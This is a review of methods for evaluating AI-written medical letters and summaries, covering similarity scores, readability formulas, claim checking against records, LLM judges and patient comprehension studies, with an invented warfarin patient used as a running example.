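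A wrong dose is this kind of error, and numbers seem to be a particular weakness. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on thousands of financial sentences in which they had changed only a number. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% received a similarity score of 0.97. In another example, changing 4% to 40% lowered the score less than changing 3.56% to 4%. This happens because the software breaks some numbers into fragments, so that "3.56" becomes three pieces, and then pairs each piece with whatever looks most like it, such as "4" with "40".

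BERTScore detects some changes to numbers. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed the number in a sentence by different amounts, the version with the smallest change scored higher than the version with the largest in 92% of cases. But when they compared changes across different sentences, using trickier alterations such as an added decimal, BERTScore identified the smaller change only 48% of the time, no better than chance. A version of BERT with extra training on financial documents did no better. The researchers expect the same problem in medical records, though they did not test any. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found the same problem in general text, where swapping numbers, dates, or "he" and "she" hardly affected the score.

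Unrelated sentences can have a BERTScore well above zero, so a score of 0.97 does not mean that 97% of the content is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores so that random pairs of sentences average zero. For instance, if random pairs averaged 0.80 before rescaling, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.85.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Similarity scores are poor at detecting factual errors. *FFCI* (2020) compared BERTScore with people's judgements of whether one-sentence news summaries were faithful to the article, and found a correlation of only 0.13. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations of emotional text, and counted an error as critical if it distorted the writer's feeling. On average, translations with one critical error scored at most three points lower than translations with one harmless error.

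*SQuALITY* (2022) shows how a high correlation can mislead. It collected quality ratings for 200 model-written and 100 human-written summaries. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings across all 300 summaries, but close to zero within each group. It could distinguish the human-written summaries, which people preferred, from the model-written ones, but it did not identify the better summaries within either group. A hospital that wants to know which of its letters to worry about can only compare letters within one group.

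*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found that ROUGE and BERTScore were strongly correlated on summaries that combine several medical studies. A rise in both scores is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

Some recent results are more favourable. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) studies computer-written reports on a type of X-ray scan. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores correlated at 0.53 to 0.56 with clinicians' ranking of the reports, ignoring the sign, and at 0.45 to 0.48 with their ratings of medical safety. Word overlap is probably more informative there than in a letter to a patient, because radiologists use fairly standard phrases. Even so, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the clinicians' rankings, and the researchers still want experts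 to judge safety.

These scores are still used, now often with an LLM judge. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of clinical notes, averages seven similarity scores to limit the influence of any one, and adds two LLM judges. All seven scores compare the note with the same reference, so averaging cannot remove weaknesses that come from that comparison. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) calls BERTScore an imperfect proxy for clinical quality, and uses human labels for 1,800 answers to medical questions to check both BERTScore and its judge.

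### Doctors' texts as references

A similarity score is unreliable when the reference text is poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, ROUGE-L agreed with human ratings on one collection of articles but had a correlation of −0.27 with faithfulness ratings on another, where the reference summaries were poor.

Hegselmann and colleagues found a similar problem in texts for patients. Their references were discharge instructions written by doctors, taken from a public database from a Boston hospital. They compared an older summarisation model trained on about 80,000 of these texts, Llama 2 trained on 100, and GPT-4 given five examples or none. The older model had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 44 out of 100, followed by the larger Llama 2 with 41 and GPT-4 with 38 to 39.

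The two medical students then rated 20 summaries from each system without knowing which system had written them. They rated GPT-4 clearly highest on all five qualities, including consistency with the record and simple language. The older model, previously in first place, came last or close to last. It had learned to write most like the doctors, and the students gave its summaries about the same ratings as the doctors' own.

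The students also found 286 unsupported statements in 100 of the doctors' texts. Most were probably not mistakes. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, or may have changed a prescription just before the patient left, and the students compared each text with only one section of the record. Still, a system that had only that section could only have produced those statements by guessing. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed them from Llama 2's 100 training examples, the model's unsupported statements fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

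Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured this gap on a larger scale, for summaries that doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. They used a language model to split the doctors' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found 18.8% of them, and the rest included decisions that doctors made on the day of discharge, such as follow-up plans. So a program that worked from the notes and reproduced every available fact would still miss about four-fifths of the facts in the doctors' summaries.

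BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with overlap on facts missing from the notes than with overlap on facts in the notes. Similarity scores also penalise useful content that is missing from the doctor's summary. Of the 6,814 supported facts that a general-purpose model included, 3,574 did not appear in that summary.

The study probably overstates the gap for two reasons. It counted a fact as supported only if the notes contained it directly, which excluded a doctor's reasonable conclusions from several test results. Also, a letter to a patient usually starts from a finished discharge summary, which already contains the last day's decisions, so the problem is smaller there, although the 286 statements in Boston show that it still occurs.

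### The Essen experiment

Even a carefully written reference can favour the wrong system. Pakull and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers, using their oncologist's 47 letters as references. Lay readers and clinicians had already assessed 33 of the letters positively.

Each model wrote every letter with two different prompts. The first contained style rules and short instructions for each section. The second added one expert-written example passage for each section the model had to write, to convey the hospital's tone and level of detail. The researchers then divided the oncologist's letters into 410 sections and compared them with the models' versions.

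The example passages improved scores on ROUGE-1, BERTScore and a German readability formula for all eight models. Letter length moved significantly closer to the oncologist's for five of the eight. The only automatic score without a consistent gain came from a language model that rates the complexity of German text.

Llama-3.3-70B had the best overall results in the automatic evaluation, so the researchers chose it for the expert review. The seven cancer specialists marked errors in 50 letters, two versions for each of 25 patients.

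| Measure | Prompt without example | Prompt with example | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | With example |
| Median BERTScore F1 | 0.53 | 0.63 | With example |
| Median readability grade (lower is easier) | 10.88 | 10.73 | With example |
| Letters with at least one critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | Without example |
| Median expected editing effort (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.5 | 3.0 | Without example |
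| Ratings of 0 to 6 out of 10 for recommending the draft | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | Without example |

The most common type of error also changed, from language errors without the example (37% of all errors) to factual errors with it (48%). A doctor can spot a clumsy phrase by reading the letter, but has to check the letter against the minutes to find a wrong drug.

The specialists' notes explain much of the increase. The model had copied content from the example into six letters for other patients, and the specialists marked 18 critical errors of this kind. One patient's minutes recommended assessment for a clinical trial aimed at that patient's mutation. The letter left out the trial and recommended olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared in the example but not in the minutes. Other letters described a standard treatment as unapproved or cited trials from the example as evidence.

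An invented case shows how the same habit can raise the score. Suppose the oncologist would write to Mrs Hill, "Please have your blood test at the heart clinic in 7 days", and the prompt includes an example for someone else with the same sentence but 14 days. A model that copies the example gets the timing wrong but 11 of 12 words right, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92. Without an example, the model might write "You need a blood test in a week", which is correct but scores 0.30. The example teaches the model to write like the author of the references, which can raise its ROUGE and BERTScore results.

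The increase from 5 letters with a critical error to 10 is not statistically significant. Both versions cover the same 25 patients, so only patients with a critical error in one version and not the other provide evidence of a difference. That evidence is strongest if all five patients whose first letter had a critical error also had one in the second, and five more had one only in the second. If the example made no difference, all five of those additional errors would occur in the same version about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>). Pakull and colleagues analysed the number of errors per letter and found no significant difference on any of the specialists' measures, although most of the differences were in the same direction.

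The copied passages are better evidence than the doubling, because a model cannot copy from an example it has never seen. But they come from six letters by one model, and other models may copy less. The study also used the automatic scores to choose which model's letters the specialists would read, so it is not known whether one of the seven lower-scoring models would have made fewer critical errors.

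### Readability formulas

A readability formula needs no reference text. The best known in English is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

This sentence explains Mrs Hill's new medicine: "Warfarin makes your blood clot less easily, so it lowers your risk of a stroke." It has 15 words and 20 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × (20/15) − 15.59 = 5.85 + 15.73 − 15.59, or about 6.0. US health authorities recommend this level for patients, and most AI-written clinic letters miss it, according to Sheldon and colleagues.

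Replacing two words in the sentence gives "Warfarin makes your blood clot more easily, so it raises your risk of a stroke." This is false and might frighten the patient out of taking the medicine, but the formula gives it the same grade. The original 15 words in random order would also get that grade. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true or complete, or whether the reader knows what a clot is.

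A writer can also improve the grade by making the explanation worse. If we cut "so" and write two sentences, "Warfarin makes your blood clot less easily. It lowers your risk of a stroke", the grade falls from 6.0 to 3.2, but the reader has to work out that the second fact follows from the first.

The formula comes from *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), which was part of an effort to make training manuals easier for US Navy recruits. The researchers gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and asked them to fill in the gaps in 18 passages from the manuals, where every fifth word was missing. Each passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the readers filled in at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted these grades from the length of words and sentences, and stated that it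 was specifically for Navy use.

The grade therefore predicts how well young recruits would fill in gaps in a technical manual, whereas Mrs Hill is 71, has just spent days in hospital, and is reading about her own heart. Kincaid and colleagues also suspected that older formulas exaggerated the difficulty of manuals that repeat the same technical words. The grade could likewise exaggerate the difficulty of a good letter about warfarin, which has to use that word many times. The formula counts its three syllables every time, although Mrs Hill only has to learn the word once.

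The Essen results also show the limits of readability formulas. The German formula, which uses average sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables, rated Llama's letters with the example slightly easier than the oncologist's, at 10.7 against 10.9. But a language model that rates complexity from 1 to 7 gave Llama's letters 4.5 and the oncologist's 2.8. Pakull and colleagues think that the models shortened the sentences without simplifying the genetics. They caution that the size of the gap is uncertain because the complexity model was trained on general German texts.

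### Readability grades and readers' ratings

*Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* compared readability formulas with readers. Cork and Hopcroft calculated five readability scores for the 23 original letters and for ChatGPT's versions. Four scores, including Flesch-Kincaid, did not change significantly. The fifth, the Gunning Fog index, fell from 12.4 to 11.4, equivalent to a drop in reading age from 17 to 16. This is weak evidence of a difference, because there is a fair chance that one of five tests will produce such a result by luck.

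Fifteen patient representatives with no medical qualifications then read the letters. Nobody saw both versions of the same letter. On a scale from 1 to 5, they reported a much better understanding of ChatGPT's versions:

| Question | Original letters | ChatGPT's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the diagnosis | 2.88 | 4.46 |
| Understanding of the treatment plan | 3.17 | 4.47 |
| Understanding of the language | 2.61 | 4.41 |
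| Overall understanding | 3.12 | 4.46 |
| Need for medical help to understand the letter (lower is better) | 3.67 | 2.23 |

All five differences were highly significant. Cork and Hopcroft attribute the contrast to ChatGPT's plain-language explanations, which made its letters longer (348 words on average against 244) and tend to make sentences longer. Readability formulas treat longer sentences as harder to read, but an added explanation may help someone who has never heard of an irregular heartbeat understand the rest of the letter.

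The size of the improvement should be treated with some caution because consultants had addressed 21 of the 23 original letters to other doctors. Most of the comparison is therefore between a letter written for patients and one written for doctors. Readers may also have been able to tell from this difference which letters came from ChatGPT. However, the rating of overall understanding also rose for the two letters that consultants had written to patients, from 2.79 to 4.38. Nine of the fifteen readers were 65 or older, eight had a degree, and all spoke English as their first language, so the study does not show how well people who struggle with reading would manage. It also recorded how well readers thought they understood the letters, but did not test their understanding.

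Readability formulas and readers sometimes agree. Roberts and Partridge (2006), in *How useful are post consultation letters to patients?*, sent 84 heart and lung patients two letters about the same appointment: a copy of the one to their family doctor and one that the specialist had dictated for them. The patients circled everything they did not understand. The letters dictated for patients had better readability scores and contained fewer terms that patients could not understand. The doctors had replaced technical language with ordinary words, which tend to be shorter, so the formula could detect the change. The circles were more useful than the scores for improving the next letter, because they marked the specific words that patients did not understand.

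## Automatic checks against the patient's record

Similarity scores and readability formulas do not use the patient's record, so they cannot show whether a letter gives Mrs Hill's warfarin dose correctly. Two other kinds of automatic check compare the letter with the record and need no reference text. In claim checking, a program splits the letter into single statements and searches the record for evidence for each one. In the second kind, an LLM judge reads the letter with the record and grades it against written criteria, such as "includes every change to the patient's medicines".

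### Support and coverage

Suppose a system writes this letter to Mrs Hill: "You have an irregular heartbeat. Take 5 mg of warfarin each evening. Have a blood test in 7 days." The record supports all three claims in the letter, so the letter's support is 3 out of 3. To measure coverage, an evaluator takes each fact in the record and checks whether it appears in the letter.

| Fact in Mrs Hill's record | In the letter? |
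|---|---|
| She has an irregular heartbeat | Yes |
| She starts warfarin, 5 mg each evening | Yes |
| She must stop taking aspirin | No |
| She needs a blood test in 7 days | Yes |
| She should seek help if her stools turn black | No |

Coverage is only 3 out of 5. Mrs Hill would probably keep taking aspirin with her warfarin, and might not recognise the bleeding this can cause. A claim checker would find no errors, because it tests only what the letter contains.

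Another letter might give all five facts and add "You can stop warfarin after three months". Its coverage is 100%, but the record supports only 5 of its 6 claims. Averaging support and coverage would give this letter 92% and the shorter one 80%, although following the added advice could lead to a stroke. The average also doesn't show that one letter needs a sentence deleted and the other needs two added.

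A system can raise its support by writing less. A letter containing only "You have an irregular heartbeat" would have perfect support. A copy of the whole record would have perfect support and perfect coverage, but Mrs Hill might not understand any of it.

Coverage is also harder to define for a real record. Mrs Hill's record is invented and contains only facts that she needs, but a real one may contain hundreds of details that would be useless in a letter, so somebody has to decide which facts count towards coverage.

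### Checking claims with VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested a claim checker on accounts of 100 hospital stays, using real records from a public database. The system works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into simple statements, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease".
2. A search program finds the facts in the patient's other notes that are most relevant to each statement, up to 50 of them.
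3. An LLM judge compares the statement with those facts, marks it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

One summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nurses had recorded a planned procedure as the reason, so the judge marked the statement "not supported". In Mrs Hill's case, "Take 50 mg of warfarin" should get the same verdict. An invented heart scan should get "not addressed", because her record mentions no scan.

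Each step can go wrong. The model took a sentence that listed several tests and findings and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart scan cannot show. The search can also miss evidence. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose as the search returned more facts and had not levelled off at 50.

To test VeriFact's verdicts, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the correct answer on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians matched each other on 84.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician.

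That conclusion is too strong, because a majority verdict is easier to match than a single colleague's. Suppose each clinician is wrong about 8% of the time, independently of the others, and there are only two possible verdicts. Two clinicians would agree 85% of the time, but either of them would agree with the majority of three other clinicians about 90% of the time. Most of VeriFact's advantage could come from this difference. The advantage also almost disappeared when the researchers split the text into smaller claims (88.8% against 88.5%).

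Most statements in the machine-written summaries were true to the record, and those are easy to label. Among sentences that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", clinicians agreed with each other only 31% of the time. Agreement is bound to be lower in this group, because it excludes every sentence that all three clinicians accepted. But these are the sentences for which a hospital would want a checker, and their correct labels are the least certain.

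VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that the notes did not contain. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if a doctor edits a machine-written draft. For example, Mrs Hill's doctor might add a sentence about a bedside conversation with her, and the checker would flag it.

Added explanations raise the same problem. "Warfarin makes your blood clot less easily" is not in Mrs Hill's record, so it would get the same verdict as the invented scan. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, has the judge decide separately whether the discharge note supports each claim and whether the claim is good medicine for this patient. Advice to call a doctor about a fever can be sound even if the note never mentions fever, but telling a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen is harmful, although nothing in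 the note contradicts it.

This separates helpful additions from dangerous ones. It does not help with the invented scan, because that is a statement about the past rather than advice. Claims about the patient's history still need support in the record.

### How well LLM judges agree with clinicians

An LLM judge can grade a whole text at once. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, using summaries of patients' earlier visits that a language model had written for clinicians. Seven physicians had already rated the summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The researchers gave several models the same notes, summaries and scoring rules. The best judge, GPT-o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the physicians on 40 test summaries, where 1 means identical ratings. It took 22 seconds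 and cost about 5 cents per summary, while physicians needed about 10 minutes.

This agreement is strong, but it is between the median of seven physicians and the median of seven runs of the judge, and taking medians reduces the effect of individual errors on both sides. A hospital that ran the judge once on each letter should expect weaker agreement. Some of the researchers work for Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software.

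A single figure for nine qualities can also hide a weakness in one of them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately.

Four other studies show how much the question matters:

- Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, had senior physicians choose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary contained each fact, and seven physicians made the same judgement.
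- *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* had a judge, a senior eye specialist and a trainee rate 640 answers to patients' questions about their eyes.
- In *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician chose the better of two simulated explanations to a patient leaving hospital, in 49 cases.
- *CARE* (2026) compared clinicians' labels with automatic labels for each sentence of the source, which counted as an omission if it was important and missing from the summary.

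The table gives kappa in every row except the last, which gives F1. Figures within a row can be compared with each other, but the kappa values cannot be compared with the F1 values.

| What was judged | Automatic judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen key fact is present (Grolleau and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of answers about eyes (judge and senior specialist) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
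| Completeness of answers about eyes (judge and senior specialist) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Better of two discharge explanations (*DischargeSim*) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Omitted sentences in hospital summaries (*CARE*) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The judges did at least as well as another clinician at deciding whether a given fact is present or a given answer is right. They did worse on completeness and overall preference. The gap was small in *CARE*, perhaps because it splits the question of completeness into one small decision per sentence.

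The result for key facts is encouraging, but it depends on which facts the physicians chose. Only 5 of the 90 facts they chose were about follow-up. If a physician picked Mrs Hill's diagnosis, warfarin and blood test as the three key facts, the letter that leaves out the aspirin and the black stools would get full marks. The physicians also chose the facts from a discharge summary written by a person, so the method needs human work for every patient.

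### Why judges miss omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested directly whether LLM judges detect omissions. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each, removing one fact in 293 pairs and adding or altering one in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where guessing would give 50%.

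Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on removed ones. Asking explicitly whether anything important was missing made the judges flag more notes, but did not make them much better at distinguishing notes with omissions from accurate ones. With a yes-or-no question, they flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the accurate ones.

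Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text to examine. The judge can compare a stated dose of 50 mg with the record, but if the letter never mentions aspirin, nothing in it prompts the judge to check for aspirin. So they had a model first list the important facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. This method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the accurate ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. That is an improvement, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

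The lead author works for Composo, a company that runs such judges, although the results are unfavourable to them. The researchers gave the eight judges no allowance for step-by-step reasoning, to match the usual budget for such checks. The long prompt worked only once they restored that allowance, so a more expensive judge may do better than the eight. The notes were for clinicians, and nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to letters for patients.

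DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, studied chatbot answers to medical questions, written for patients, using GPT-5 Mini and two models derived from Llama as judges. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for harmful omissions, the best judge had a 56% chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one. The best figure on a larger set was 66%, but some of those labels came from another language model. Even with the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. Stronger current models might do better.

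Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only about a quarter of the time. For example, the clinician said one answer should have warned against exercising with weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge said it lacked general safety advice and a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Judges that look for gaps also raise many false alarms. *OmitEHR* (2026) had two clinicians review 250 omissions that a pipeline with an LLM judge had flagged in hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 83 of them, but both confirmed only 17. The clinicians' disagreement shows that experts do not share one list of what a summary must contain. Written rules may reduce this kind of disagreement, at least between models. In the study by Fox and colleagues, two models that graded the importance of facts without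 guidance hardly agreed (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models that followed a written grading guide reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts, though the change of models and facts may explain part of the difference.

### The missing names in 103 cancer summaries

A low score may not mean that anything important is missing. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) studied an app in which people with cancer record symptoms, medicines, weight and mood between appointments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised these entries for clinicians, not patients. A judge built on a Mistral model then graded 103 summaries.

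The judge's completeness scores averaged 0.86 out of 1 but varied widely, and at least one summary scored zero. When the researchers read the low-scoring summaries, they found that most had lost marks because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence, so the low scores mostly did not reflect missing clinical information. The writing model's instructions required the name in every sentence. That may be a reasonable rule for the app, but a clinician who has opened a patient's page hardly needs it.

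The judge also gave 23 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness to the data. Some contained real errors, such as a wrong weight or a past chemotherapy appointment described as upcoming. Others had only broken a formatting instruction. One lost marks for giving a date as 21 November when the data had 21 November 2025, which hardly seems an error.

All the authors work for Careology, the company that makes the app. Clinicians at a London hospital trust also rated summaries, mostly favourably, but they used different criteria from the judge, so the study has no figure for agreement between the clinicians and the judge. Its most useful result comes from the researchers' reading of the low scores, without which the company might have spent its time making the summaries longer.

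### HealthBench and fixed test questions

General tests of medical AI also use LLM judges, but under easier conditions. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, for which physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if it describes something an answer should not contain. GPT-4.1 grades an answer by checking it against each criterion, and the points for the criteria it meets are added up to give a score.

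HealthBench tests every model on the same conversations, so physicians have to write the criteria only once. Letters need criteria specific to each patient, because "tells the patient to stop aspirin" applies to Mrs Hill but would be wrong for many other patients. At ten criteria per letter, a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year would need 500,000 criteria. It could use general criteria instead, such as "lists all medicines to stop", but then the judge would have to work out from each record which medicines belong on the list, and judges do this poorly.

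*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is as much as a judge can reasonably achieve on such questions.

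The choice of judge still affects the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma model as the judge instead of GPT-4.1. On one part of HealthBench, Gemma's score for an OpenAI model was 6.4 points below the published figure for that model, although Gemma agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. This difference matters little if researchers compare all their systems with one judge, but it matters more to a hospital that has set a pass mark and then replaces its judge with a newer model.

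### Judges with the writer's blind spots

If one model both writes and judges a letter, a gap in its medical knowledge can affect both steps. A model that does not connect ibuprofen with bleeding might recommend it to Mrs Hill and then approve its own advice. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. The risk is smaller when the judge only compares a claim with a passage from the record than when it must decide whether an addition is safe or an omission is important.

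Models may also favour their own writing, but Croxford and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. In 55% of ratings, GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least one point lower than Mixtral, a model from another company, scored them. This test covered only favouritism, and two models that are equally strict about style can still miss the same drug interaction.

A hospital could use several judges. If three judges each miss 10% of critical errors, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. If they miss errors for the same reason, such as a gap in their shared training texts, all three will still miss close to 1 in 10.

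The evidence on groups of judges is mixed. In the study by Grolleau and colleagues, ten models voting together agreed with physicians better than any single model did. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judges decide whether 50 answers expressed the right amount of uncertainty. All four accepted more answers than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Accepting an answer when at least two judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with that clinician, compared with 0.55 for the best single judge. Voting can remove random errors, which may be most of the problem when judges check whether a particular fact is present, but it cannot remove a leniency that all the judges share.

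Judges from different companies do not always have the same biases, though. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gave three commercial models the same answers and scoring rules. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them only 28% to 30% of the time. On another set, Claude matched the physicians more often than they matched each other. A judge that is reliable for one kind of text therefore needs testing again before it is used on another.

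### Errors in the record

These checks all assume the record is correct. If someone typed 50 mg instead of 5 mg into Mrs Hill's record, a check would find a letter with the overdose fully supported and fail a letter with the correct dose. Chung and colleagues point out that an old mistake can remain in earlier notes after a doctor has corrected it in a later one, and the search may still find it.

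Clinicians' notes contain many such differences from what happened. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 7 and 11 per note in the two collections they used. More than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Counting these is a strict standard, because a concise note may leave facts out for good reason, but the discrepancies also included outright errors and tentative remarks recorded as firm diagnoses.

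Transcripts also contain errors. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) examined false alarms from a judge that looked for hallucinations in notes made from recorded consultations. Most concerned legitimate summarising, but six came from mistakes in the transcript, including a nonexistent 4 mg dose of the drug Lasix. Records can also be incomplete. In the cancer study, clinicians marked some summaries down for dosing errors, and the researchers found that the app had never passed the relevant information about medicines to the model.

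The second question in *DischargeBench*, whether a claim is good medicine for this patient, offers some protection against errors in the record. A judge could flag 50 mg of warfarin as an unusual dose even if it matches the record. But if the doctor meant 3 mg and typed 5, the judge would have no reason to flag it, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose. The letter would then pass both checks, and the mistake might not be found until Mrs Hill's blood test a week later.

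## What patients understand: ratings and comprehension tests

A letter can pass every check against the record and still confuse Mrs Hill. To find out whether a letter is clear, researchers have to give it to readers. They can ask whether readers like it or prefer it to another letter, ask whether readers think they understand it, or test readers on its content. The results can differ a great deal. Mrs Hill might give her letter five out of five for clarity and tell the nurse that she understood all of it, then go home and stop taking warfarin when the letter told her to stop taking aspirin.

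A patient who has misread an instruction can be sincerely confident that she understood it, so she has no reason to complain about it. Holderried and colleagues cite estimates that as many as 78% of patients misunderstand something important about their hospital treatment or what to do afterwards. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) add in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* that patients may be unaware of these gaps.

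### Preference votes

Researchers who evaluate general text often show people two versions and ask which is better. *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, a review, describes a medical example by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 exchanges from an online forum where verified physicians answer the public's questions. Evaluators compared the physicians' replies with ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's replies 78.6% of the time and rated them higher for quality and empathy.

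Patients can vote for a fluent text that is wrong, especially if the texts that are easiest to read are also the least accurate. *FactPICO* (2024) found this pattern in three models' plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more false information than Alpaca, an older and weaker model, and there was a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Newer models may have reduced this trade-off. But a patient who sees only the summaries would probably vote for the simpler one, and would have no way to notice its errors.

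Patient votes make more sense for judging tone, because patients know best whether a letter sounds cold. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, a trial in emergency eye care, compared discharge texts by GPT and by clinicians by patient vote, and its title summarizes the result.

### What patients think they understand

*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer who had a routine CT scan at the Technical University of Munich. Half received the standard report, which radiologists write for other doctors. The other half received a version that Llama 3.3 had simplified and a radiologist had checked. Patients then used nine seven-point scales to rate how much mental effort their report took, how well they understood it and how useful it was.

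Median reading time was two minutes for the simplified reports and seven for the standard ones. According to TUM's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), 80% of patients with a simplified report found it easy to understand, compared with 9% of those with a standard one, and 82% found it helpful, compared with 29%.

The researchers assigned patients alternately rather than at random, so staff could predict which report the next patient would get. They also did not hide from patients which version they had. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap between 80% and 9%. A more serious problem is that the researchers conclude that simplification improved comprehension, but they measured only ratings and reading time. They did not, for example, ask patients whether their tumour had grown and check the answer against the scan.

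For example, one original report noted a small pericardial effusion. The model's simplified version mentioned "a small amount of fluid around your heart", called this a common finding, and left it to the doctor to decide whether it needed attention. Most readers would find that clear and reassuring. But in someone with cancer, fluid around the heart can be a sign that the disease has spread, so a high rating for the passage doesn't show that the reassurance was justified.

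Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They graded the factual errors as severe in 4% of the reports and the omissions as severe in 4%. They corrected the reports before patients read them, so the patients' ratings are for the combined work of a model and a radiologist.

Zaretsky's team in New York followed its expert review with a randomised trial, which NYU Langone Health said would test whether AI-written discharge instructions improve patients' comprehension and satisfaction. The trial ran from January to May 2025 with 61 patients, who received either GPT-4's instructions or the standard ones. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

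*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, a trial at NYU Langone Health, does not include a comprehension test among its registered outcomes. Its primary outcome, the main result that researchers choose in advance to measure, depends only on the text. A summary succeeds if it describes the main diagnosis and treatment simply and has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of at least 6 and below 8. A letter that wrongly told Mrs Hill to take 50 mg of warfarin could therefore succeed, while an accurate letter at grade 5 would fail for being too easy. The secondary outcomes include a survey that asks patients whether the instructions were easy to understand and empathetic, and whether they feel safe with them. Even a positive result would not show that patients knew what to do at home.

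Other researchers ask patients about the conversation with their doctor. Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, planned two randomised trials in Dresden that measure the quality of communication when neurosurgery patients receive a medically checked plain version of their documents before a consultation. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received such summaries described better interactions. Ratings are a sensible measure here because the patients took part in the conversation. A misunderstanding also does less harm before a consultation than after a discharge, because the doctor has a chance to correct it.

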